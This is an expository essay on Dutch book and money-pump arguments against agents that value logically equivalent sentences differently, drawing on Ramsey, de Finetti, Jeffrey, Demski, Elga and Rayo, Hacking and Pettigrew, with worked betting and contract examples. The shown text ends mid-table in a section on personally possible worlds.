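# Money pumps against agents that value logically equivalent sentences differently

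## Two prices for one state of affairs

Two sentences are logically equivalent when they have the same truth value in every circumstance that logic allows. An agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) can still value them differently, because it has missed the equivalence or because it cares about the wording. Since the 1920s, philosophers have argued that an adversary can exploit such an agent by offering trades that look acceptable to it but together cost it money. The argument is easy to accept when the equivalence is obvious, but its force is much less clear when finding the equivalence takes a long computation.

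An agent trades tickets on sentences about a town with a mill and a port. Each ticket pays 1 dollar if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent's price for a sentence is the amount at which it will buy or sell that ticket. It prices "the mill and the port will not both close" at 60 cents and "the mill stays open or the port stays open" at 45 cents. The adversary sells the agent the first ticket and buys the second from it, which puts the adversary 15 cents ahead before either ticket is settled.

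| What happens | Adversary's cash from the two trades | Adversary's result on the first ticket | Adversary's result on the second ticket | Adversary's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both close | +15 cents | 0 | 0 | +15 cents |
| Only the mill closes | +15 cents | −100 cents | +100 cents | +15 cents |
| Only the port closes | +15 cents | −100 cents | +100 cents | +15 cents |
| Neither closes | +15 cents | −100 cents | +100 cents | +15 cents |

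The two tickets pay in the same three rows, so the payouts cancel. The price gap is the adversary's profit on each pair, and an agent willing to trade ten thousand pairs would lose $1,500.

The example assumes that the agent buys and sells each ticket at a single price. The philosopher of science Gillies points out in *The subjective theory* that stock-market dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling. Suppose the agent instead buys at 5 cents below its price and sells at 5 cents above. It will now pay 55 cents for the first ticket and ask 50 for the second, so the adversary's gain shrinks to 5 cents. A margin of 7.5 cents each way eliminates the gain. The adversary can exploit a price gap only when the gap is wider than the two margins combined.

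### Prices as degrees of belief

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed this idea of inferring beliefs from betting prices. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was published only in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti had a full account by April 1928 and published first. Ramsey measured a belief by how far a person will act on it, and a bet is a convenient action to measure. He had considered measuring the strength of the feeling that accompanies a belief, but gave that up because people often feel almost nothing about the beliefs they hold most firmly.

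In Gillies's description of the procedure, Ms A wants to know how strongly Mr B believes that some event will occur. Mr B names a number *q*, his betting quotient. Ms A then chooses a stake *S*, which may be positive or negative, and Mr B pays her *qS* and receives *S* if the event occurs. A negative stake means he is selling the bet. Since he does not know whether he will be buying or selling when he names *q*, he has no reason to overstate or understate it. With a stake of 1 dollar, *q* is his price in dollars. The stake has to be small compared with Mr B's wealth but large enough for him to think about it. De Finetti ran the exercise on his students with Italian football results and also invited the porter, who nearly always did best.

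A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. Prices are coherent when they agree with some probability distribution over the circumstances that count as possible. By the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's prices break the axioms of probability, there is a Dutch book against it at those prices. The axioms require that no price is negative, that a tautology (a sentence true on every line of its truth table) costs 1 dollar, and that when two sentences cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate prices.

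The proof constructs a set of bets that guarantees a loss for each way of breaking an axiom. Suppose two sentences can't both be true, and a ticket on a sentence pays a dollar if that sentence is true. The agent prices the tickets on the two sentences at 20 and 30 cents, but prices a ticket on "one or the other" at only 40. The adversary sells the agent the two separate tickets for 50 cents and buys the combined ticket from it for 40, which leaves the agent down 10 cents. The agent can't win this back, because it collects a dollar and pays out a dollar if either sentence is true, and no one pays if neither is.

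None of the axioms is about equivalence, but together they imply that equivalent sentences have the same price. Let *A* and *B* be the two sentences about the mill and the port. Because they are equivalent, exactly one of *A* and not-*B* is true, so their prices must add up to 1 dollar. The prices of *B* and not-*B* must also add up to 1 dollar, so *A* and *B* must have the same price. An agent that prices them at 60 and 45 cents therefore violates the axioms, whatever price it puts on not-*B*.

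Coherent prices are safe from such books. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this converse separately in 1955. If the agent's prices obey the axioms, the adversary's average gain is exactly zero when each possible outcome is weighted by the probability those prices give it. Gains that are all positive can't average zero, so the adversary fails to profit in at least one possible outcome. Without this result, the theorem would be a poor argument for coherence, since an agent would have little reason to make its prices coherent if coherent prices were just as exploitable.

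The theorem concerns bets that an agent would find acceptable, so an agent with two prices for the same state of affairs need not actually lose money. It may decline to trade, or never meet a clever adversary. It may also accept two bets separately but refuse them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a traveller who has 4 dollars, needs 2 for the bus, and would risk 2 dollars on either of two wagers but would not take both.

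Another objection is that an adversary who reversed the trades, buying the first ticket at 60 cents and selling the second at 45, would give the agent a certain 15 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and asks why the chance of a sure gain does not cancel the threat of a sure loss. His solution is to let agents accept bets they find favourable as well as bets they find exactly fair. In the mill and port example, an agent that prices both sentences at 50 cents will then sell the first ticket at 60 and buy the second at 45, gaining the same 15 cents. Coherent agents can therefore have the sure gain too, and only the agent with the price gap is open to the sure loss.

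Ramsey seems to have cared less about the money than about the inconsistency the loss reveals. If someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, he wrote, that person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Brad Armendt, a later defender of the argument, calls this defect "divided-mind" inconsistency, which means giving conflicting evaluations to the same option. On this reading, the 15-cent loss is a symptom of the inconsistency, and it matters little whether an adversary ever turns up to exploit it.

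### Dutch books and money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free. The standard example uses cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* sets it in 1955, with a candidate who holds an offer of a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. He prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000 because it pays a lot more, prefers an associate professorship at 5,500 to that because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him 20 dollars for each exchange. After three exchanges, the candidate has his original contract and is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can offer him the same exchanges again.

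A Dutch book exploits the prices an agent puts on bets about uncertain events, and someone has to declare those bets won or lost and pay them out. The dean exploits the candidate's preferences instead, so he needs no uncertain event and has his money as soon as each exchange is done. In both cases, the complaint is that every step looks acceptable to the agent but the whole is plainly a bad deal.

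Gustafsson adds a condition that will matter a great deal for equivalent sentences. A money-pump argument has force only if the agent knows in advance what decision problem it faces, because losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. Foresight stops the dean's simple version. A candidate who foresees the third exchange will take the first and refuse the second. He ends with the assistant professorship, which he prefers to his original offer, and he has not paid for anything he could have kept for free. Gustafsson therefore builds other versions that offer the costly trade at the start and work against agents who look ahead.

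### Why textbook probability never meets the problem

Nearly all advanced treatments of probability start from the axioms Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, which assign probabilities to sets of outcomes. For the town there are four outcomes: both the mill and the port close, only the mill closes, only the port closes, or neither closes. "The mill and the port will not both close" and "The mill stays open or the port stays open" both pick out the set containing the last three. A probability function gives each set one number, so it cannot give the two sentences different prices.

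Philosophers say that probability attaches to propositions, where a proposition is the claim a sentence expresses about the world, whatever its wording. Equivalent sentences are usually taken to express the same proposition. This is convenient, and it causes no problems in most of statistics. Gillies regards the difference between de Finetti's events and Kolmogorov's sets as unimportant, since translating from one to the other is fairly easy. Translating from sentences can be harder, because an agent that reads contracts, questions or formulas has to work out which set of outcomes each one describes. Textbooks assume this has already been done.

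### Kinds of equivalence

The work needed to check whether two sentences are equivalent depends on what makes them equivalent. For the mill and the port, a truth table is enough. It lists every combination of true and false for the basic sentences, and the sentences being compared are equivalent if their truth values match in every combination. Two basic sentences give four combinations and fifty give more than a quadrillion, but the procedure always ends.

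Other pairs need first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". "Not every ship in the harbour has insurance" is equivalent to "some ship in the harbour has no insurance", but a truth table cannot show this because it treats "every ship has insurance" as a single unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, "if *b* has *F* then something has *F*", which is not a tautology even though anyone who bets against it is certain to lose. No general procedure can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is a logical truth, so none can decide equivalence either. A search through all possible proofs will eventually find one if two sentences are equivalent, but it may run forever if they are not.

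A third group of pairs is equivalent only given some stated axioms, and these pairs are called provably equivalent. "The warehouse holds 391 crates" and "the warehouse holds 17 times 23 crates" are equivalent given the axioms of arithmetic, but not by logic alone, which does not define "times". This is by far the most demanding kind of equivalence, because any two theorems of arithmetic are provably equivalent. An agent whose prices are coherent relative to the axioms must price every theorem at 1 dollar, however long its shortest proof. Someone who prices Fermat's Last Theorem at 90 cents because they have not heard that it has been proved is incoherent in this sense.

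The probability axioms involve the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers require a price of 1 dollar only for tautologies, others for all logical truths, and others for all necessary truths, such as "nothing is both red and green all over". The broader the class, the more sentences an agent must price at 1 dollar to avoid a Dutch book.

Computer scientists have terms for how much work a problem takes. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, and problems with such algorithms are usually treated as feasible. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. Deciding whether two sentences have the same truth table is in coNP, because a single row on which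 they differ proves that they are not equivalent. No one knows of a certificate for equivalence that is always short.

The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed it as unsolved on 28 November. That same day, Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reported rumors that it had been solved, but treated a solution as hypothetical. If P equaled NP, truth-table equivalence could be tested in polynomial time, but there would still be no general test for first-order equivalence.

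### Savage's remote digit

The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory of rational choice based on personal probabilities, raised a problem for his own theory in "Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability" (1967). He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires people to act on all the logical consequences of what they know, including the value of that digit. The person would therefore have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that any attempt to do so would lead to paradox, but could not show it.

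Imagine ten tickets, one for each possible value of the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, where the ticket with the correct digit pays a dollar and the others pay nothing. An agent that can't compute the digit might reasonably price each ticket at 10 cents. These prices add up to a dollar, as they should, but they are still incoherent relative to the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that one ticket is worth a dollar and the other nine are worth nothing. An adversary who knew the digit could buy the right ticket and make a profit of 90 cents, but no one has the computing power to find it.

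The betting test gives an odd result when an agent must post a price on a sentence that it knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, with no idea which. Any price strictly between $0 and $1 exposes the agent to a sure loss, while a guess of exactly $0 or $1 might be right. Yet fifty cents seems to reflect its uncertainty accurately. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara (1979) used cases like this to argue that the best price to post can differ from the most reasonable degree of belief. They also observed that an adversary may be unable to exploit an incoherent agent when constructing the bets requires knowing a very complicated logical truth.

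The mill and port example is easy because the agent only has to check four rows, so it has little excuse for not doing so. Suppose instead that the prices are still 60 and 45 cents, but each sentence runs to several pages and the two concern about fifty businesses, while still agreeing in every circumstance. The payoff table is now enormous, but the adversary still gains 15 cents in every row. The agent could not have discovered this without a great deal of computation, and perhaps the adversary could not have either. Philosophers dispute whether a loss is "sure" when the agent could not have known about it. Does the 15-cent exploit show a fault in this agent?

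## From betting on sentences to preferring them

The agents so far have priced tickets on sentences. An agent can also simply want one sentence to be true more than another, with no ticket involved. Suppose a union negotiator can get an employer to guarantee one clause in a contract, and has two to choose from:

- Clause A: "No worker loses both the job and the pension."
- Clause B: "Every worker who loses the job keeps the pension."

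If losing something just means not keeping it, the clauses are equivalent, because each rules out only the case where a worker ends up with neither job nor pension. The negotiator has not noticed this. Clause B sounds to her like a promise and clause A like a warning, and she would pay up to $30 to have B in the contract instead of A. Is anything wrong with that preference, and can an adversary profit from it more than once?

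### Desirability belongs to propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory of choice, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), suits this kind of case because people in it believe and desire the same things, namely propositions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, even an act is a proposition, one that the agent has the power to make true. Each proposition has a desirability, which Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, also calls its "news value". If p₁, …, pₙ are the mutually exclusive ways in which p can be true, then

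Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ) × P(pₙ | p)

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. Suppose the employer's plant may change hands, and the only possible buyers are its managers, which the negotiator values at 80, and a rival firm, which she values at 20. If she thinks that a sale would go to the managers with probability 0.75, "the plant changes hands" has a desirability of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. If that probability rises to 0.9, the desirability rises to 74, although she likes each buyer exactly as much as before.

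The theory can also start from preferences and derive probabilities and desirabilities from them. Its distinctive axiom is Averaging, which places "p or q" between p and q in the agent's ranking when p and q cannot both be true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. That person should rank "one or the other" below a sure visit to the first and above a sure visit to the second. A further axiom, Impartiality, in effect provides a test of whether the agent finds two propositions equally probable. In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying these axioms, along with transitivity, completeness and some technical conditions, fit some pair of probability and desirability functions, though the pair need not be unique.

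As in textbook probability, equivalent sentences express the same proposition, which here is a set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be). Clauses A and B therefore have the same desirability, and the theory cannot describe the negotiator's strict preference for B. Strictly preferring B to A means finding B at least as desirable as A but not finding A at least as desirable as B, which is a contradiction if A and B are the same proposition.

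Giving each sentence its own desirability would also stop Jeffrey's equation from fixing the value of "the plant changes hands". The equation works out that value from the two possible sales, which treats the sentence as interchangeable with "the plant goes to its managers or to a rival". In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) raise a similar difficulty about choice. A pianist can press a key with the ring finger of the left hand, which is both "use second finger from left" and "use fourth finger from right". A theory that lets these sentences differ in value has to specify which one determines whether the pianist should do it.

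### Demski's generalized Dutch book

Jeffrey's axioms need their own defence. Jeffrey conceded that one of them, Impartiality, "is there because we need it". In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017), Abram Demski tried to support the theory with exploitation arguments instead. Demski uses "generalized Dutch book" for the whole family of Dutch books and money pumps. Demski eventually wanted a decision theory for agents with limited processing power, but the post first tries to recover the classical theory.

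Demski's agent has a Boolean algebra of propositions, a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not" in which the usual laws of logic hold as identities, so "p and q" is the same element as "q and p". Given any non-empty set of propositions, the agent's choice function returns those it might pick. It must return at least one, which amounts to assuming that the agent can compare any two options. Demski adds imaginary money and imaginary contracts that each pay a fixed sum if a given proposition is true. At any moment the agent holds a prospect, which consists of a proposition, a sum of money and a stock of contracts.

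Demski assumes that more money is always better, that a small enough charge never overturns a strict preference, and that a large enough one always does. The amounts of money can be infinitely large or small because Demski did not want these assumptions to restrict the agent's preferences about the world.

The adversary first gives the agent a prospect, then makes a series of offers. Each offer is a set of prospects that includes the one the agent already holds. If the agent is indifferent, the adversary picks for it. After the last offer, the adversary tests propositions, which come out true or false, and the contracts pay.

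The agent has regret if, by its own preferences, its final prospect is no better than what it would have had by keeping its starting prospect. If it still holds its original proposition, Demski compares the two assuming the same tests and the same results. If it has traded for a different proposition, the tests might have gone differently without the trade, so it has regret only if its final prospect is no better than any result the starting prospect could have led to. A generalized Dutch book is a strategy for the adversary that leaves the agent with regret however the tests turn out, and strictly worse off in at least one case. For example, an adversary can easily exploit an agent that pays $10 for a contract worth at most $1.

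The argument for Averaging uses this game. Suppose an agent prefers "the plant changes hands" to both a sale to the managers and a sale to the rival. The adversary starts the agent with whichever sale it prefers, here the one to the managers, and charges a little to swap it for "the plant changes hands". A test then reveals the buyer. The agent ends up with one of the two sales, minus the charge, and is worse off than when it began in either case.

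Similar arguments give transitivity, the probability axioms and the rule of expected utility. The values of $1 contracts determine the probabilities, as ticket prices did earlier. Demski also proves a converse. If an agent's preferences follow such probabilities and utilities, they can be extended to money and contracts in a way that no adversary can exploit. Demski was still uneasy about the result, partly because assumptions about money had been added to suit the proofs, and wondered whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different decision theory.

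The equivalent clauses A and B are a single element of the Boolean algebra, so the adversary cannot offer one in exchange for the other, and none of the theorems implies that an agent will lose money by valuing them differently. The argument simply assumes that equivalent sentences have equal value. It also assumes that deduction takes no time or effort, since a contract pays as soon as the proposition the agent holds entails the one named in the contract, however long the proof.

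### Building the pump

The pump that follows extends the same game to agents whose options are sentences. Demski does not consider such agents, and neither Demski nor Elga and Rayo construct this pump.

Suppose the negotiator starts with clause A, and the adversary is a consultant who controls the drafting. The consultant charges her $20 to replace A with B, and she accepts because B is worth $30 more to her. But preferring B to A is not a cycle, so the consultant can collect only one fee. The negotiator does not even regret the trade in Demski's sense, because she would rather have B and $20 less than have A.

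The adversary could repeat the trade with the mill and port tickets thousands of times, because an agent can hold any number of copies of a ticket. The contract, however, contains only one guarantee. The consultant could look for a wording the negotiator likes better than B, then one she likes better still, without ever running out of wordings. But she will never pay more for a rewording than it adds in value. If A is worth $500 to her and no wording is worth more than $600, the fees cannot total more than $100. Only an agent whose values have no upper limit could lose an unlimited amount this way.

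The consultant can't profit by taking her back to A and starting again, either. She will give up B for A only if the consultant pays her at least $30, and $30 is the most she would pay to return to B. To make money repeatedly, the consultant needs a way to move her from B to A without paying her.

A proof may provide one. Two other wordings lie between B and A:

- Clause C: "Every worker keeps the job or the pension."
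- Clause D: "There is no worker who keeps neither the job nor the pension."

Going from B to C, C to D, or D to A is an obvious rewriting. Suppose the negotiator is indifferent between the two clauses in each step but still prefers B to A by $30 when she compares them directly. With clauses this short, she would probably see at once that A and B are equivalent. A realistic case might need thousands of steps, but three are enough to show the mechanism.

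| Trade | Clause she now holds | She pays | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | – | $0 |
| A for B | B | $20 | $20 |
| B for C | C | $0 | $20 |
| C for D | D | $0 | $20 |
| D for A | A | $0 | $20 |
| A for B again | B | $20 | $40 |

Each circuit costs her $20 and returns her to the clause she started with. She now has strict regret in Demski's sense, because she could have had A and kept the money. With bets, settlement replaces the free rewritings, because once two equivalent tickets have paid, the agent has the same cash whichever one it held.

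An indifferent agent might prefer to keep what it has. Demski avoids this problem by letting the adversary choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its version of the standard money pump, assumes that people will happily trade for anything they find at least as desirable. A consultant who could not rely on that willingness might pay the negotiator a cent for each rewriting. This would cost 3 cents per circuit here, but a proof of 2,000 steps would use up the whole $20 fee.

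The pump works because the negotiator's preferences are not transitive. B is as good as C, C is as good as D and D is as good as A, yet B is better than A. No single scale of value can produce this pattern, since equal values at every step would make A and B equal in value. Elga and Rayo make a parallel argument about belief. An agent's degrees of belief respect an entailment if the agent is no more confident of the premise than of the conclusion. If they respect every obvious entailment in a chain, they also respect the entailment from the first sentence to the last, even if no one would find that one obvious. So any rule that requires a single set of degrees of belief to respect all the obvious entailments also requires it to respect some that are far from obvious.

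An agent with a single scale of value, on which B stands $30 above A, must value at least one sentence in the chain differently from the next. With three steps, at least one of the obvious rewritings must make a difference of $10 or more. With 3,000 steps, the agent could spread the $30 evenly, at a cent per step, but if it then ignores differences of a cent, the pump works again. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* has a similar case about coffee. The drinker can't taste one extra lump of sugar and so prefers to do without it, but can taste two extra lumps and prefers to have them, so the preferences are cyclic. The extra lumps add up to a real difference in sugar, however, while the rewritings don't change the guarantee at all.

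### Whether the pump stops itself

The free steps from B back to A also prove that the two clauses are equivalent. If the negotiator remembers the three rewritings she accepted along the way, she can draw this conclusion, and she will then refuse to pay another $20. Against an agent that learns in this way, the pump works only once, and only if the consultant collects the fee before beginning the proof. If the negotiator had started with B, she would have learned of the equivalence on the way to A, before paying anything. Gustafsson's condition that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance would also protect her, because a list of the offers contains the proof.

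At each step, she only has to remember that the current clause means the same as the one she started from. She might still doubt a proof of several thousand steps, since one faulty rewriting would be easy to miss. But if she has those doubts along the way, she will want some payment for each step, which raises the consultant's costs.

Elga and Rayo offer a model of this kind of learning. In one of their examples, Professor Moriarty arranges for John Watson to be offered a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. One part of the sentence is equivalent to "it is sunny", another to "it is windy", and a third to "it is not both sunny and windy", so the sentence cannot be true. At first Watson thinks it might well be true. He then considers small pieces of the sentence one at a time, and each piece makes an obvious logical fact available to him, which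 he retains. By the end he gives the sentence probability zero and declines the bet. In the model, thinking about the next piece is itself an option, and Watson takes it because he expects it to be worth the effort.

Watson escapes because Elga and Rayo give him a perfect memory. Demski's agent considers only the current offer when it chooses, so in effect it forgets its earlier choices. Demski thought this assumption was a weakness of money-pump arguments generally, because it invites the objection that an agent can refuse further trades once it notices the pump. To keep charging for the same rewording, the consultant needs someone who forgets the proof, or who remembers it but fails to apply it to the next offer.

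### Ignorance and fragmented knowledge

If the negotiator pays because she doesn't know the clauses are equivalent, she is mistaken about what they say. She wants protection for the workers, and she would want her $20 back as soon as someone showed her the proof. Ordinary standards of rationality allow for such ignorance, as Elga and Rayo argue with another example. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson could read the answer on a note that Moriarty has accidentally left within easy reach. It is clearly reasonable for Watson to look. Standard theory implies that he should not bother, because it treats him as already knowing the answer, as with Savage's digit of pi.

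Someone can also know a fact and fail to use it. Elga and Rayo describe two people trying to complete an English word that ends in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and would say yes if asked whether it ends in those letters, but only one of them thinks of it while working on the puzzle. Elga and Rayo call the other person's knowledge fragmented. They represent such a person by an access table, which gives a separate, coherent set of probabilities for each kind of choice situation. The person maximizes expected utility using the probabilities for the current situation. They add in a footnote that a fuller version could also give each situation its own values.

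A negotiator with fragmented knowledge might say, if asked, that A and B are equivalent, and still pay for B when the consultant offers it during a tense meeting about job losses. In Elga and Rayo's basic model, the proof that A and B are equivalent would stop her from paying again, because any logic she learns in one situation becomes available in all the others. They chose this for simplicity, and they say that in a more general model, what she learns would probably not become available in every situation, so she could follow the proof on Monday and pay again on Tuesday. Elga and Rayo do not discuss money pumps of this kind, but their theory suggests that fragmented agents are the most likely victims of a repeated one, provided the adversary can keep them from thinking of the proof whenever the fee comes up.

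Their model also includes possible worlds in which words such as "and" and "or" do not behave in the standard way. In some of those worlds only one of the two clauses is true, so "clause A is true" and "clause B is true" are different propositions even though the algebra is still Boolean. Neither work draws this connection, but if Demski's agent had such an algebra, it could value the two clauses differently and still be safe from generalized Dutch books, because the algebra would allow a test in which only one clause was true. Demski's theorems require equal value only for sentences that the theorist has already decided to treat as one proposition.

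### Caring about the wording itself

Now suppose the negotiator knows that the clauses are equivalent, keeps this in mind, and still wants B. The contract may be going on a notice board, where B will reassure the people who read it, or she may just like how B sounds. She pays $20 and gets the wording she wanted. If the consultant then offers to rewrite the clause at no charge, she will refuse any version that loses what she likes about B, so the consultant can't move her back to A for free.

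Jeffrey's theory can describe this negotiator. "The contract contains the words of clause B" and "the contract contains the words of clause A" are true in different worlds, so they can have different desirabilities. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, which for her includes the words. But this defence works only if the trade changes an actual text. Suppose an agent wants B to be true more than it wants A to be true, even if no one ever writes or says either. An adversary who sold it the truth of B in place of the truth of A would have nothing to deliver, because A and B are true in exactly the same worlds.

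A more general objection is that anyone accused of inconsistent preferences could defend themselves by drawing finer distinctions. The philosopher John Broome made this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem cyclic, but Maurice says that staying home after turning down the mountains would make him look like a coward, while staying home after turning down Rome would not. He therefore counts them as two separate outcomes, which removes the cycle. If people can always split outcomes in this way, the transitivity axiom rules out no pattern of choices.

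Broome suggests two remedies. The first is a principle of individuation, by which outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets Maurice count them as different, but holds that rationality requires him to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Both remedies conflict with moderate Humeanism, the view that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with each other. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) concluded that moderate Humeanism cannot be sustained.

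Broome's argument extends naturally to the contract, although it is not about logical equivalence. If the clause will hang where anxious workers can read it, its wording has effects that could justify paying $20. If the contract will sit unread in a safe, a justification is much harder to find, and on Broome's view the negotiator should be indifferent. That verdict rests on a judgement about which differences are worth caring about, not on the presence of an adversary. Someone who thinks that liking the sound of a sentence is reason enough to prefer it will reject the verdict.

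James Dreier, who wanted to save moderate Humeanism, proposed a less demanding test. As Mamou describes it, Maurice's preferences are rational if he cares about which alternative he turned down, and irrational if he had not noticed the cycle or did not care about the difference. The corresponding test for the negotiator is to show her the proof and ask whether she still wants to pay. Mamou objects that Dreier's formal version of the test, which relies on comparisons between options that Maurice could never face, is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. In Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that the description of a problem captures what matters to the agent, and judging that description requires a separate theory.

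The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes another response, which is to accept that preferences can always be made to fit the theory and to use the theory to describe what people want, not as a standard they might fail. On this view, neither Maurice nor an agent that cared about wording would have done anything wrong.

The pump therefore gives no reason to think that caring about wording is irrational in itself. It can still help to show whether a concern for wording explains an agent's choices. If the negotiator values the wording of clause B, she will refuse at least one of the rewritings on the way to A, or ask for money to accept it. If she accepts all three without compensation and then pays $20 to get B back, her concern for wording does not explain the payment.

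## What counts as a sure loss when the equivalence is unknown

The negotiator who pays for a rewording has an excuse if she has never seen the proof that the two clauses are equivalent. Mathematicians once had the same excuse with the axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma, which are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, thinks that before anyone had proved this, a person could rationally have been more confident of one than of another. Yet anyone who posted different prices for bets on them was open to a Dutch book even then, whether or not anyone could have found it.

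Let A and B now be the two long sentences about fifty businesses, priced at 60 and 45 cents by an agent that does not know they are equivalent. The case against the agent goes like this:

1. At these prices, the agent will buy a ticket on A for 60 cents and sell a ticket on B for 45.
2. Since A and B are equivalent, the two trades together cost it 15 cents whatever happens.
3. It is irrational to have prices that commit one to losing money whatever happens.
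4. So the agent is irrational.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "whatever happens", which appears in steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is true if the phrase means "in every circumstance that logic allows", but step 3 is most convincing if it means "in every circumstance the agent has to take into account". An agent that has not found the equivalence has to take into account the possibility that A is true and B is false, in which case it would end up 85 cents ahead. The argument works only if both steps are about the same set of circumstances, so its success depends on which set that should be.

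### An adversary who knows no more than the agent

A bettor who already knows the result can easily guarantee a win. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) gives the example of Betty, who knows that someone has tossed a fair coin but not how it landed. She will pay 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. An adversary who has seen the coin and offers her the ticket only if it landed tails is sure to win, but nobody would conclude from this that Betty is incoherent.

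In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), Ian Hacking extended this idea to logic. He proposed that a suitable adversary must know no more than the agent does about either logic or facts. An agent is then incoherent only if someone who knows no more than it does could be sure of winning its money. This rules out an adversary who has worked through all fifty businesses, just as it rules out one who has looked at the coin.

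The axioms of probability change to match. As Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, explains, Hacking replaces "logically impossible" with "known by the agent to be false". In terms of prices, the revised axioms are:

- No price is negative.
- A sentence that the agent knows to be true costs 1 dollar.
- If the agent knows that two sentences are not both true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.

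An agent that breaks one of these rules can lose for certain to an adversary who knows only what the agent knows. If the agent knows that a sentence is true but sells the ticket for 90 cents, anyone who shares that knowledge can buy the ticket and make 10 cents. Hacking needs a strict sense of "know" for this to be a real relaxation. A student can know that *p* is true, know that *q* is true if *p* is, and know the rule for inferring *q*, yet not know *q* because the student has never put them together. In a looser sense of "know", anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would already know every theorem.

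Gustafsson limits money pumps in a similar way by requiring that the agent know its decision problem in advance. *Money-Pump Arguments* also bars the exploiter from using knowledge about what will happen that is "unavailable" to the agent. It's not obvious how these limits apply to the negotiator, who may know every offer word for word without knowing that two of the clauses are equivalent. If knowing the decision problem includes knowing the equivalence, the first requirement rules out every pump that relies on her ignorance of it. It's also unclear whether the equivalence counts as "unavailable" to her, since anyone with enough time could find it, but she may not have the time.

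Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart treats two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. The rule therefore does not settle whether the negotiator, when she swaps A for B, has paid for something she could have kept for free. To say that she has, one must already believe that she ought to be indifferent between the clauses. A full circuit avoids this difficulty because it returns her to the exact words she started with, but it also takes her through every step of the proof.

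### Pettigrew's personally possible worlds

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who has developed Hacking's idea, asks which possible worlds should count when we say that one choice is worse than another in every world. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses being rational with being right.

Suppose instead that a sure loss is a loss in every metaphysically possible world, meaning every way things really could have been. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture are two names for one man, so they aren't different people in any of these worlds. Someone who doesn't know this might bet that Carmichael was a protégé of the civil rights organiser Ella Baker and also that Ture was not. The two bets could form a Dutch book, but nothing in the person's evidence reveals it.

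Moving to all logically possible worlds helps this person but not everyone. A first-year logic student may be halfway through the truth table for Peirce's law, the tautology "if (if (if *p* then *q*) then *p*) then *p*". It seems reasonable for the student to become more confident with each row, but the theory requires certainty before the student fills in any rows.

For Pettigrew, being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources, judged from one's own limited perspective. The worlds that matter are therefore the personally possible ones, those that the agent's own evidence and reasoning have not yet ruled out. These may include logically impossible worlds, and they exclude many logically possible ones, such as those in which something the agent has just seen did not happen.

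A theorem of de Finetti's turns this into a rule for prices, because it holds for any set of worlds. In each world, a sentence has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An agent's prices in dollars are safe from a Dutch book over a set of worlds exactly when each sentence's price is a weighted average of its values in those worlds, with the same weights for every sentence and no negative weights. The weights must add up to 1. This rule gives the ordinary axioms of probability when applied to the logically possible worlds, and the norm that Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism when applied to the agent's personally possible worlds.

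Pettigrew illustrates the norm with a sentence and its two halves. The same method works for two equivalent sentences. An agent that has not compared A with B has four personally possible worlds:

| A | B | Adversary's total after selling A at 60 cents and buying B at 45 | Does a proof of equivalence rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +15 cents | No |
| True | False | −85 cents | Yes |
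| False | True | +115 cents | Yes |
| False | False | +15 cents | No |

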